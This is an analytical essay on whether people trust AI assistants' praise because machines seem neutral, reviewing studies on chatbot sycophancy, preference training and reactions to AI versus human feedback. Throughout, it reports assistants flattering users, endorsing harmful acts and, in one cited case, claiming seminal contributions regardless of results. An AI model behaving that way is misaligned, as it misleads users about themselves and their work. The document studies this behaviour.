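# Perceived machine objectivity and the persuasiveness of praise from AI assistants

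## The claim and the background it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often praise their users, and experiments show that their approval can change what people believe about themselves. One explanation, perceived machine objectivity, is that people think a computer is neutral because it has no friendship to protect and no wish to spare their feelings, so they take its compliments more as an assessment than as a kindness.

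Suppose a researcher describes a new idea to a friend over lunch, and the friend calls it brilliant. She enjoys the praise but doesn't believe it, because the friend likes her and would have said something kind anyway. That evening she types the same description into a chatbot, which calls the idea original and important, and the next morning she starts drafting a paper. The chatbot's praise is realistic. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recounts four attempts to have AI systems do research on their own, in which Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code claimed "seminal contributions" for the work regardless of the results.

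The explanation runs in three steps:

1. People see machines as neutral.
2. They therefore do not discount a machine's praise, as they would discount a friend's.
3. The praise therefore changes their beliefs about themselves or their work.

The argument's first step rests on what psychologists call the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine judges better than a person because it is a machine. Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, summarizes the whole argument in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* (2026). He says that depriving someone of the truth may do more harm when a computer does it, because users subconsciously view a computer as more objective than a person.

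Discounting means giving praise less weight because the speaker has another reason to offer it. This is sound, because praise is strong evidence of good work only if it is much more likely when the work is good than when it is bad. Suppose the researcher gives her idea an even chance of being good, and expects her friend to praise 95% of good ideas and 90% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the friend's praise should raise her estimate from 50% to about 51%. If she assumes that the chatbot praises 90% of good ideas but only 30% of bad ones, its praise should raise her estimate to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show that she could go wrong by underestimating how often the chatbot praises bad ideas. If it in fact praises 90% of them, her estimate should have stayed at 50%.

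The researcher may be right that the chatbot has no wish to please her, but she is wrong to conclude that it isn't biased in her favour. A bathroom scale has no social motives either, yet it can read two kilos light for everyone who steps on it. The three-step claim depends on people confusing a lack of motive with a lack of bias. The researcher knows about the friendship that biases a friend, but she never saw the training that biased the chatbot.

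### How an assistant without motives comes to favour its user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user whether or not this is deserved. Early work, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews, dealt mainly with opinions and facts. It found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, and that assistants backed down when a user disputed something true. Later tests also covered personal advice and the user's self-image.

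The usual explanation for why assistants tend to agree with users starts with how developers build them. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, and then train it on human preferences. In that last stage, people choose the better of two replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the people comparing replies like agreement, the reward model will score it highly and the assistant will learn to agree.

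*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when preference training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief. In the idealised case, training multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement with the false belief then grows exactly when agreeing replies have a larger average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. For example, suppose a model agrees half the time before preference training, every agreeing reply earns one unit more reward than every correcting reply, and β is 1. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the rate goes from 50% to 73%. Under the same conditions, a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time ends below 3%, so a model that already strongly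 favours the correct answer has some protection. The derivation needs only raters who slightly prefer agreement and a procedure that optimises for their choices, without assuming that the model wishes to please.

There is now good evidence that this account is incomplete. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small models, using the copies their developers publish after every training stage. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the social sycophancy test, the large increase came earlier, when fine-tuning on example conversations raised scores from 41–53% in the raw text predictors to 75–84%.

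A larger open model behaved differently. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured how much more often a model endorses an option once the user has stated a preference for it. In OLMo 3.1 32B, this difference grew from 19 to 42 percentage points during preference training. Human approval is therefore one source of sycophancy, though its importance probably varies by model, and the example conversations that developers select are another. Commercial companies do not publish their intermediate models, so outsiders cannot tell how much each source contributes in ChatGPT or Claude. This matters little for the three-step claim, because either source produces a system that favours its user without wanting anything from her.

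### How common sycophancy is

The best-known measurement is Study 1 of Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in the journal Science. They put three sets of prompts to eleven language models:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which also had human answers;
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the forum had blamed the poster;
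- 6,560 statements in which someone describes a potentially harmful act, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document.

The outcome was the action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that affirmed what the user had done or planned, counting only replies that took an explicit side. On the advice requests, humans affirmed the asker 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The models cleared the poster in 51% of the forum cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

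The paper's headline is that AI "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans", and Scientific American took this to mean 49 percent more likely. Read that way, a human rate of 39% would imply about 58% for the models. The true figure is much higher. A table in the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title gives each model's rate on the advice requests, from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for DeepSeek-V3. The eleven rates average 87%. The gap is therefore 48 percentage points, and the models affirmed people more than twice as often as humans did. (The 49 itself may be the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results for the three sets.)

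The comparison is less dramatic than that for two reasons. First, the researchers left out replies that took no explicit side, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests and 69% of the human ones. Counting all replies, GPT-5 explicitly affirmed 39% of askers and humans affirmed 12%, while the models that affirmed least were at about the human level or below it. Second, the human answers came from professional advice columnists and highly rated Reddit comments. These are strangers writing for an audience, and a friend would presumably be gentler. The study shows that chatbots affirm people more than strangers do, but it did not measure whether they flatter people more than friends do.

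The forum result also needs care. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared the poster half the time. The models might also hold different moral views from Reddit users. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) raises this objection to human baselines in general, because a gap between models and people may reflect broader disagreement rather than a tendency to please the user. A better test is to present the same quarrel from each side and count how often the model clears whoever is telling the story.

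Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used that test in November 2026, along with three others: whether a reply validates the user, softens its criticism, or accepts the user's framing of events. Their models are also much newer. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, on systems such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Klem and Peters compared the consumer apps with the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use and that most earlier studies had tested. Pooled over the four measures, the rates of social sycophancy were these:

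| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

In three of the four cases, the public gets the more sycophantic version. DeepSeek is the exception because of the two-sided test, where it cleared both parties in 82% of quarrels through the API and 43% in the app. Deciding by coin flip would clear both parties in 25% of quarrels, so even the app's rate suggests that DeepSeek tends to side with whoever is speaking.

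The pooled rates probably overstate the problem, because validation and soft criticism are sometimes just good manners, as Klem and Peters accept. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that human replies scored as more sycophantic after they were rewritten to sound more receptive, even though their conclusions stayed the same.

The most relevant measurement for a researcher with an idea comes from *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), which scored how much praise a reply contained and subtracted the amount justified by the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. Getting a sum right justifies some praise for a five-year-old, for example, but not for an engineer. By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excessive praise. Claude overpraised in only 0.3% of chemistry questions but in 41.9% of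 moral-reasoning tasks, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9%. Claude also called the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" poetic and contemplative. The paper did not test research ideas, but they seem more likely to draw the higher rate because there is no answer key for their promise, as there is for chemistry questions.

Developers have worked on the problem since. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that slightly more of its replies were too discouraging. Outside evidence on the newest models is mixed. Parikh tested 106 models, the latest from autumn 2026, on twenty everyday choices. Newer models agree less often when a user fishes for agreement, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" about a name for a cat. Averaged over all twenty choices, adding "right?" lowered agreement by 39 percentage points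 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with a neutral question. But when the user first announced a decision ("I've settled on Luna") and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average.

### Terms for reading the experiments, and the rival explanations

None of this shows why people believe the praise. To find out, psychologists mostly vary the source label, giving everyone the same text but telling some readers that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. These experiments can measure perception, which is what people say about the adviser, such as how much they trust it, and influence, which is how much their own beliefs and intentions change. The two don't always match. For example, a reader may rate her trust in a chatbot at two out of seven and still become more confident that her idea is good.

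A mediator is a step through which one thing affects another. If the label "AI" makes an adviser seem more objective, and this makes its praise more convincing, then perceived objectivity mediates the effect of the label. A moderator changes how strong an effect is. If flattery influences people who think their adviser is objective more than people who do not, then perceived objectivity moderates the effect of flattery. The three-step claim requires mediation, so a finding of moderation is consistent with the claim but does not prove it.

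Studies often report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If praised participants rate their idea 0.3 points higher on average than the other group does, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 0.2. Researchers usually call that small. A random member of the praised group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time.

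Three other explanations compete with the claim. People may value a machine's approval less than a person's, in which case the same praise should be less persuasive when labeled "AI". Flattery may work regardless of who delivers it, because people like to hear good things about themselves. If so, the label should make little difference to how persuasive the praise is. Or the claim may reverse cause and effect, and people may judge the adviser objective because it told them they were right.

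## The case that machines persuade because they seem neutral

The idea that people believe machines because machines seem neutral is older than today's chatbots. In an early experiment, the communication researchers S. Shyam Sundar and Clifford Nass showed people identical online news stories and varied only who had supposedly picked them: news editors, other users, the reader or the computer. Readers rated the stories as better when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had picked them. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, attributed this to the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine's choices are objective and free from ideological bias.

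The argument about praise extends this from choosing news to judging people and their work. In its strongest form, it requires only that users don't discount a chatbot's praise the way they automatically discount a friend's. They don't have to think the chatbot is always right, or even like it.

### From a guess about news readers to a questionnaire

Sundar's MAIN model describes how people judge what they read online when there is too much of it to check. A feature of the technology gives the reader a cue, which brings to mind a rule of thumb that she uses to judge quality quickly. For example, the name of a medical association on a web page may bring to mind the rule that experts can be trusted. MAIN stands for the four features the model covers: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. The machine heuristic falls under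 agency. It works only if the reader notices that the source is a machine, the rule comes easily to mind, and it seems relevant to her judgment.

According to Sundar, people mostly apply such rules without noticing, and when asked why they believed a message, they say it felt credible. This helps the three-step claim, because a user could deny that her chatbot is neutral and still treat its praise as neutral. It also makes the claim harder to test. If people can't report the belief, questionnaires about trust will not reveal it, so researchers have to measure how much praise changes what people think of themselves or their work.

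The 2008 chapter gives limited support to the claim about praise. Sundar wrote only that the machine heuristic "probably" explained the news result, and readers liked the stories best when other users, rather than the computer, had picked them. He also expected the heuristic to weaken when an interface looks human. What he called the social presence heuristic, in which the user reacts as though someone were there, may then take over. He thought social presence might matter more for emotional content, and the machine heuristic more for tasks like selecting news.

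ChatGPT writes fluently in the first person, and compliments are highly emotional content. Sundar's model could therefore equally predict that users will take a chatbot's praise the way they take a person's. A defender of the claim could plausibly answer that the two reactions may combine, with a user enjoying the warmth of the compliment and also assuming that a machine had no reason to fake it. However, Sundar described the two rules as alternatives that switch on and off.

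Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, asked 160 people to book a flight through either a machine or a human chat agent, which then requested their credit card details. People were more willing to give the details to the machine, but only if they already believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. For everyone else the kind of agent made no difference, so the belief moderated the effect of the agent. However, participants only reported what they intended to do, and the belief concerned data safety rather than neutrality.

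In Penn State's news release about the experiment, *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the researchers suggest that people may trust machines more because they believe machines don't gossip or have unlawful designs on their data. Sundar warns that the people who build and run the machines might have such designs. A user who trusts a chatbot's praise could be making the same mistake if she considers the program's motives but forgets those of the company that trained it.

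Yang and Sundar (2024), in another paper titled *Machine heuristic*, turned the idea into a questionnaire. They wrote statements based on their own definition of the belief and on 270 people's answers to open questions about machines. They gave the statements to 448 people, used factor analysis to find which answers rise and fall together, and checked the resulting pattern on another 411 people. The finished scale has seven items that measure how strongly a person holds the belief. The researchers also produced six sets of words for machines, which they treat as components of the belief: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

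Only one of the six, "fair", is about neutrality. Someone can score high on the scale because she thinks machines are fast and know a lot, without having a view on whether they are impartial. The definition has also shifted, from objectivity in 2008 to security and trustworthiness in 2019 and superior performance in 2024. If a study finds that people who score high on the scale are easier for a chatbot to flatter, this would show that some kind of faith in machines matters. The three-step claim depends on faith in their neutrality, which researchers would have to measure separately.

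The machine heuristic can also make people trust machines less. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI* (2024) looked at content moderation, where software or people decide which posts to remove, and found that some users apply a positive machine heuristic and others a negative one. Political ideology, fear of AI and trust in other people helped predict which. Users who distrusted other people tended to be more positive toward machines. If this carries over to praise, people who think their friends are only being nice may be especially open to a chatbot's compliments.

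### Why it is hard to discount a speaker without motives

The second step of the claim relies on the discounting principle from attribution theory, the part of social psychology that deals with how people explain behaviour. According to this principle, people give one cause less credit for any action, including praise, when they can see another plausible cause.

The principle has a counterpart, which psychologists call augmentation, for speakers who had a reason to keep quiet. If a rival for the same grant calls the idea brilliant, the researcher will probably believe it, because the praise goes against the rival's own interest. A machine that seems to have no interests would fall between the friend and the rival. The claim therefore implies that a chatbot's praise should convince more than praise from someone with an evident reason to be kind, but not that it is the most convincing kind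 of praise.

Research on persuasion distinguishes between suspecting that a speaker's view of the facts is skewed and suspecting that he sees the facts correctly but won't say so. Someone who shows an idea to a friend may suspect both, since affection may make the idea look better to the friend than it is, and tact may stop him from mentioning a flaw he noticed. A computer seems to have neither affection nor tact. Users may still doubt that it knows enough, with good reason if they have caught a chatbot inventing a reference, but that doubt applies to its criticism as much as to its praise, so it doesn't lead them to suspect that the praise in particular is inflated.

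People detect bias partly by looking for a motive. They can easily imagine a salesman wanting a commission or a colleague wanting a favour in return, but few users can picture how a reward model learns to give agreement high scores. So someone who is good at seeing through human flatterers may be no better than other people at seeing through a sycophantic chatbot.

### How large the error could be

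Suppose that one in five of a researcher's ideas is good. Before she hears any opinion, the odds that a given idea is good are 1 to 4. When someone praises the idea, she should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a good idea gets praised divided by the chance that a bad one does.

| Source of the praise | Praises good ideas | Praises bad ideas | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a praised idea is good |
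|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| The neutral judge she takes the chatbot for | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| The sycophantic chatbot she really has | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 22% |

Out of 100 ideas, 20 are good and 80 are bad. A neutral judge praises 16 of the good ideas and 16 of the bad ones, so half of the ideas it praises are good. The sycophantic chatbot praises 19 good ideas and 68 bad ones, so only 22% of the ideas it praises are good. The researcher should have raised her estimate that the idea was good from 20% to 22%, but she raised it to 50%. Her arithmetic was correct, and the error of 28 percentage points came entirely from assuming that the chatbot was neutral. This is presumably the "mismatch" whose psychological consequences Turner called profound in Scientific American. Researchers have also simulated a user who wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial.

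The mistake mainly affects praise. If the chatbot declines to praise an idea, the researcher who thinks the chatbot is neutral will estimate a 6% chance that the idea is good, when the correct figure is 8%. She is nearly right because a chatbot that flatters rarely withholds praise from a good idea. Someone who had mostly received criticism from her chatbot would therefore find that trusting it had served her well, and could then trust its next compliment too.

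Asking again makes her error worse. Suppose she describes the idea in three separate conversations, gets praise each time, and counts each reply as an independent opinion from a neutral judge. Her estimate rises to 94%. With these numbers, three compliments from the real chatbot justify an estimate of at most 26%, and less if the replies tend to repeat one another, as replies from a single model probably do.

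If she gives the chatbot a nine-in-ten chance of being the neutral judge and a one-in-ten chance of being the flatterer, its praise should still bring her estimate to 43%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the figure drops to 29%, which removes three quarters of the error. The explanation therefore works only if people are fairly confident that a chatbot is neutral, and not if they merely consider it somewhat less biased than a person.

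Neutrality alone isn't enough either. A coin flip is impartial, but it is as likely to approve a bad idea as a good one, so its approval leaves the estimate at 20%. The judge in the table persuades the researcher because she believes it is impartial and can tell good ideas from bad ones, or, in the terms of Yang and Sundar's scale, that it is both fair and expert. The strongest version of the explanation is therefore that people give full weight to a machine's supposed expertise because they perceive it as neutral.

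### Whether people expect machines to be impartial

Studies of decisions, advice and factual claims provide a fair amount of evidence that many people expect machines to be neutral, at least compared with humans. None of the experiments below tested praise.

People who imagine applying for a job tend to expect that an AI system would assess them more impartially than a hiring manager. Most would still choose the manager, because they think they'd have a better chance with a person, and some explain that a machine would take no account of their charm. Their preference shifts towards the machine when they expect the person to be prejudiced against them. This fits the claim that machines persuade because they seem neutral. If charm works on managers and not on machines, a machine's approval means more, even to someone who would rather not be judged by one. But these people are comparing an AI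 with a human. As the example above showed, they may think the AI is more impartial than a manager and still have much less confidence in its impartiality than the argument needs.

Some findings about how people expect computer judges to decide fit the claim poorly. English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, ran six experiments with 2,664 people in the United States. In the first four, participants read that a bus had killed a woman's dog and that fairly strong but uncertain evidence pointed to the Blue Bus Company. They then predicted how a human judge or a computer would decide. They consistently expected the computer to be more likely to convict. In the second experiment, for instance, they rated the likelihood of a guilty verdict at 5.3 out of 7 for the computer and 4.6 for the human.

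The fifth experiment added rewards. Participants read that a taxi had either run a woman over or rushed an injured woman to hospital, and predicted whether each judge would punish or reward the taxi company. They expected the computer to be more likely than the human to do either, by 0.88 points on the seven-point scale for punishment and 0.50 for reward. People expected both judges to lean towards the kinder decision, but the computer to lean that way less. The three-step claim assumes roughly the same about praise, that a person is inclined to be generous and a machine less so. English and colleagues caution, though, that running someone over may be a more extreme act than driving her to hospital.

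The same experiment can support the opposite conclusion. People expected the computer to hand out rewards on uncertain evidence more readily than a human would. A judge who rewards more readily will also reward more companies that did nothing, which lowers the likelihood ratio and makes each reward weaker evidence that a company earned it. English and colleagues suggest that people may think computers cannot feel doubt. If users think the same about chatbots, they could consider their praise impartial but hasty. The experiments did not measure perceived impartiality, so they can't show which belief is stronger.

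The last experiment showed that a computer's appearance can affect how people expect it to weigh evidence. People generally expect human judges to give more weight to a witness than to statistics, such as the share of a city's taxis that are blue. When participants read only text, they expected the computer to treat the two kinds of evidence alike. When they also saw a cartoon-like picture of it, they expected it to favour the witness, as they expected a human to. This supports Sundar's prediction that a humanlike interface weakens people's beliefs about machines. Many AI assistants have a human name and a friendly manner, so what people believe about "a computer" may not apply to Claude.

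Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, tested the first step more directly. They showed 233 people the same short tweet, attributed to either a human journalist or an AI news bot, and asked how objective it seemed. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic found the message more objective, more accurate and less biased. Across the whole sample, however, the attributed author made no significant difference. A difference appeared only among the strongest believers, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

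This is a problem for the claim. If the belief that machines are objective is a mental shortcut triggered by a machine source, people who hold it should rate the bot's tweet higher, but not the journalist's. Instead, they gave better ratings overall, so the questionnaire may partly measure how willing people are to believe what they read. Jung and colleagues suspect that the public has grown used to AI and that the label no longer changes much. The sample is small, and a tweet that states a fact gives readers little reason to wonder about favouritism. Still, this is one of the few recent experiments that measured perceived objectivity itself, and it did not find the general advantage for machines that the argument assumes.

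Familiarity may weaken the stereotype in another way. University of Kansas' *Study prompts new theory of human-machine communication* describes research on people who can ask either a machine or a co-worker for help. They start with the general view that machines are objective but bad at subjective judgments. With repeated use, they form specific beliefs about what a particular machine does well. They often preferred a co-worker when expertise seemed important, and a machine for simple or embarrassing questions. Their preference for a machine in those cases suggests that people do value not having a social audience. But someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years presumably judges it more by her own experience than by what she thinks of machines in general. She might have learned that it flatters. She might also have learned that it is excellent at debugging code, and then trust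 its opinion of her ideas for a reason that has little to do with neutrality.

Most of these results come from the United States or similar countries. Researchers have found much stronger deference in India. Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022), in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, interviewed 32 people there and surveyed 459, of whom 79.2% said they accept decisions made by AI. The researchers describe a kind of "AI authority", a recognised power to influence what people do even without adequate evidence of what the system can do. They saw it in four attitudes: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Self-blame is the most worrying of these for feedback of any kind, because users who blame themselves for the system's mistakes will never find out how often it is wrong.

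Neutrality seems to be part of the reason for this authority. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, a 2021 paper based on interviews, reports that AI's "neutral" and "human-free" associations lent it credence. Respondents also gave other reasons, such as the hope that AI would modernise India and overcome old inefficiencies in how the state delivers resources. Someone who trusts AI because it stands for progress might believe its praise without asking whether it is impartial. The Indian findings therefore show how much people can trust machines, but they do not isolate neutrality as the cause.

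The evidence so far is about perception. The result on influence that best supports the claim comes from the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, whose doctoral research is described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*. She ran four experiments with AI agents that varied in how human they seemed. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less they changed their answers. The second used an AI that spoke aloud and moral dilemmas, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. Again people liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more.

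The third experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated less over time with a humanlike agent, while their cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. In the last experiment, a simulated drive in a self-driving car, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

Scott-Sharoni attributes the results to people seeing machines as more objective than humans. If so, an assistant loses influence as it becomes more like a friend, as the discounting account predicts. But this explanation came after the results, and Georgia Tech reports no measure of perceived objectivity. A robotic voice might also make an agent seem better at trivia. The first result is a correlation, so people who were confident in their own answers may have been readier to see the agent as humanlike.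 The experiments do show that liking an agent and following it are different, which rules out the simplest alternative, that people follow the machines they like. A further experiment could have a warm assistant and a flat, mechanical one praise the same work in the same words. If Scott-Sharoni is right, the mechanical one should be more convincing.

Some evidence also suggests that people can find a machine convincing without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a decision with a language model or a human adviser, or received no advice. They rated the model's advice as much more convincing than the human's (5.0 against 3.5, d = 0.91) and said it had changed their minds somewhat more (d = 0.27). Yet their confidence in their decisions was almost the same after AI advice (82.7) as after human advice (83.4), and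 neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when their choices had real stakes. The model and the human advisers each wrote their own advice, so the model's higher ratings may reflect better advice rather than perceived neutrality.

The closest evidence on flattering replies comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that perceived objectivity moderated the replies' effect on users. This finding does not show that perceived objectivity mediated the effect.

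## The case that people value a machine's approval less than a person's

The opposite view starts from the same stereotype. If a machine has no feelings about anyone, its approval takes no effort and singles nobody out, so people should value it less. A colleague who calls the researcher's idea brilliant has used part of her lunch break to think about it, while the chatbot replied in a few seconds and would have done the same for anyone.

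The main evidence comes from research on customers. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how people react when a company accepts or rejects their application, for example for a loan or a membership. In most of the studies, participants learned that either an algorithm or an employee had made the decision, and then rated the company. After an acceptance, they thought better of the company and were more willing to recommend it if an employee had decided. After a rejection, it mattered much less who had decided. Most of the managers the researchers surveyed had instead predicted that customers would resent an algorithm's rejection but be equally happy with either kind of acceptance.

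Knowledge at Wharton describes one of the studies, in which participants applied to join a country club and all got in. The decision came from a real person called Sam, a plain algorithm, or an algorithm with a cartoon face that was also called Sam. Participants felt better about the club when the real Sam accepted them than when the plain algorithm did. They felt about as good about it when the cartoon Sam accepted them as when the real one did.

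Chatbots often have names and a friendly manner, so people may not discount their approval as they do an impersonal loan algorithm's. But Scott-Sharoni's participants followed robotic agents more than humanlike ones, so humanlike traits might make an assistant's approval more welcome and its advice less persuasive.

### Why people take less credit for an algorithm's approval

Yalcin and colleagues explain their results through attribution, or how people assign causes to what happens to them. People like to credit good outcomes to their own qualities and blame bad ones on someone or something else. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, the researchers describe an accepted customer as thinking, "My request was accepted because I am special and I deserve it". This is easier to think when a human has decided, because people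 assume that a human can recognise their individual merits. Acceptance by an algorithm, Yalcin told the Rotterdam School of Management (2022), "would reduce you to a number just like everyone else".

Customers rejected by a person blame that person for being subjective and biased, while those rejected by an algorithm blame it for ignoring what is unusual about them. Both excuses protect their self-esteem about equally well, which is why the gap between reactions to people and to algorithms shrinks after a rejection.

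This is a problem for the three-step claim. Customers evidently know that employees can be biased, but they seem to consider this mainly when an employee has rejected them. The discounting principle implies that accepted customers should be suspicious too, since the employee may have been kind or may have wanted their business. If people question a human's motives only after a rejection, they won't discount human praise very much, and a machine that seems neutral has little advantage over a person. A defender of the claim could reply that an employee handling a stranger's application has no friendship to protect, so customers have less reason to discount the employee's approval than a friend's praise of an idea.

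Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told the radio show Wharton Business Daily that because people expect algorithms to be more objective, an algorithm's approval might support "an even better inference you could make about yourself". "But we don't find people thinking like that," he added, according to Knowledge at Wharton's report of the interview.

Ratings of a company don't fully support his conclusion. A customer may like a club less because its admissions process feels cold, and still be just as sure that she deserved to get in. The attribution results are more relevant, since someone who credits an acceptance to her own merits has in a sense believed it. Even so, an acceptance is often evidence of something narrow. If a loan algorithm checks only income and debts, its approval shows only that the applicant's income and debts are in order, and she is right not to conclude that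 she is special. A chatbot that calls an idea original, by contrast, is commenting on what sets the idea apart.

Choi and Chao, in *For Me or Against Me?*, partly disagree with Yalcin and colleagues. They found that when an outcome was favourable, it mattered less whether an AI or a human had made the decision. When it was unfavourable, people accepted it more readily from an AI, which they presumed to be fair. Both sets of results can be right, because a person may accept a decision without liking the company that made it. But if Choi and Chao's finding extends to feedback, a reputation for fairness would mostly make people more receptive to a chatbot's criticism, whereas the three-step claim requires it to make them more receptive to praise.

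### Kind words with an AI label

Praise often comes with sympathy and encouragement, which researchers have studied more than praise itself. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of a message's words from the effect of labeling its source. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by either source.

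Someone who chooses between a chatbot and a friend normally knows which one is speaking. Experiments that change only the label on a message don't measure the effect of the chatbot's skill with words, which may make up for people valuing praise less when it is labeled as a machine's.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the reply more empathic than the others did (d = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with a different model and 272 participants, and found a slightly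 larger difference (d = 0.47).

Across the nine studies, the human label also led to more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The label had less effect on participants who suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped write the reply.

The label affected some kinds of reply more than others. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write some replies that showed understanding of the person's feelings, some that shared those feelings and some that expressed concern. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the label made almost no difference to the replies that showed understanding. People apparently accept that a machine can grasp their situation but doubt that it can share their feelings or care.

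Praise for an idea can contain all of these. "You've found a neat way around the sampling problem" shows understanding, and "I'm so excited for you" shares a feeling. If Rubin and colleagues' result carries over to praise, the label "AI" should make a researcher value the second remark much less, but have a smaller effect on the first, which tells her something about her idea.

Some participants even chose to wait for a human who would read their story but not reply. A silent reader offers no information, so these people must have valued the attention for its own sake. This is good evidence that human attention has a value that a chatbot can't easily supply, but weaker evidence about whether people believe what a chatbot tells them.

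### Feedback on people's work

The idea that machines invest nothing in their feedback has more direct support. In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, 282 American college students read the same feedback message, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human instructor. They rated the feedback labeled as human more useful, more relevant to them and easier to act on, and thought more investment had gone into it. Perceived investment, but not students' views of the AI's competence, explained the differences in the ratings for usefulness and ease of acting on the feedback. But when the students had a chance to revise, the label made no significant difference to how much they engaged with the task.

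People who value a machine's praise less because it took no effort may have a good reason as well as a sentimental one. Suppose a busy colleague writes a full page of enthusiastic comments on 20% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. Such a page is four times as likely for a good idea, so it should raise the researcher's estimate that her idea is good from 20% to 50%, as much as praise from the neutral judge in the earlier example. A chatbot will write a page about any idea, so she can learn nothing about her idea from the length of its reply.

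Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, found large differences among 192 employees in Hungary. They asked each employee to imagine a performance review that praised their punctuality with deadlines and their administrative work, and told them to pay more attention to communication. The text was always the same, but the supervisor's way of writing it varied. These are the average answers on scales from 1 to 7:

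| Imagined reaction | Supervisor wrote it | Supervisor wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, supervisor approved it | AI wrote it, sent unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good the feedback would feel | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.43 | 3.86 |
| Effect on work motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |
| Effect on performance | 5.19 | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.29 |
| Intention to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
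| Effect on relationship with supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |

Employees reacted worst when the supervisor had forwarded the AI's text unchanged. When the supervisor wrote the review and had AI polish it, their reactions did not differ significantly from when the supervisor wrote it alone. This suggests they cared much more about whether the supervisor had done the thinking than about whether the supervisor had used AI.

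The experiment is weaker evidence about chatbots than the size of the differences suggests. Employees may resent a boss who sends an unedited AI review, because the boss has skipped part of the job. A researcher who asks a chatbot for its opinion has no such grievance, because nobody owed her a reply. The employees also only imagined how they would react, and Marót and colleagues warn that drawing attention to the source may have exaggerated the effects.

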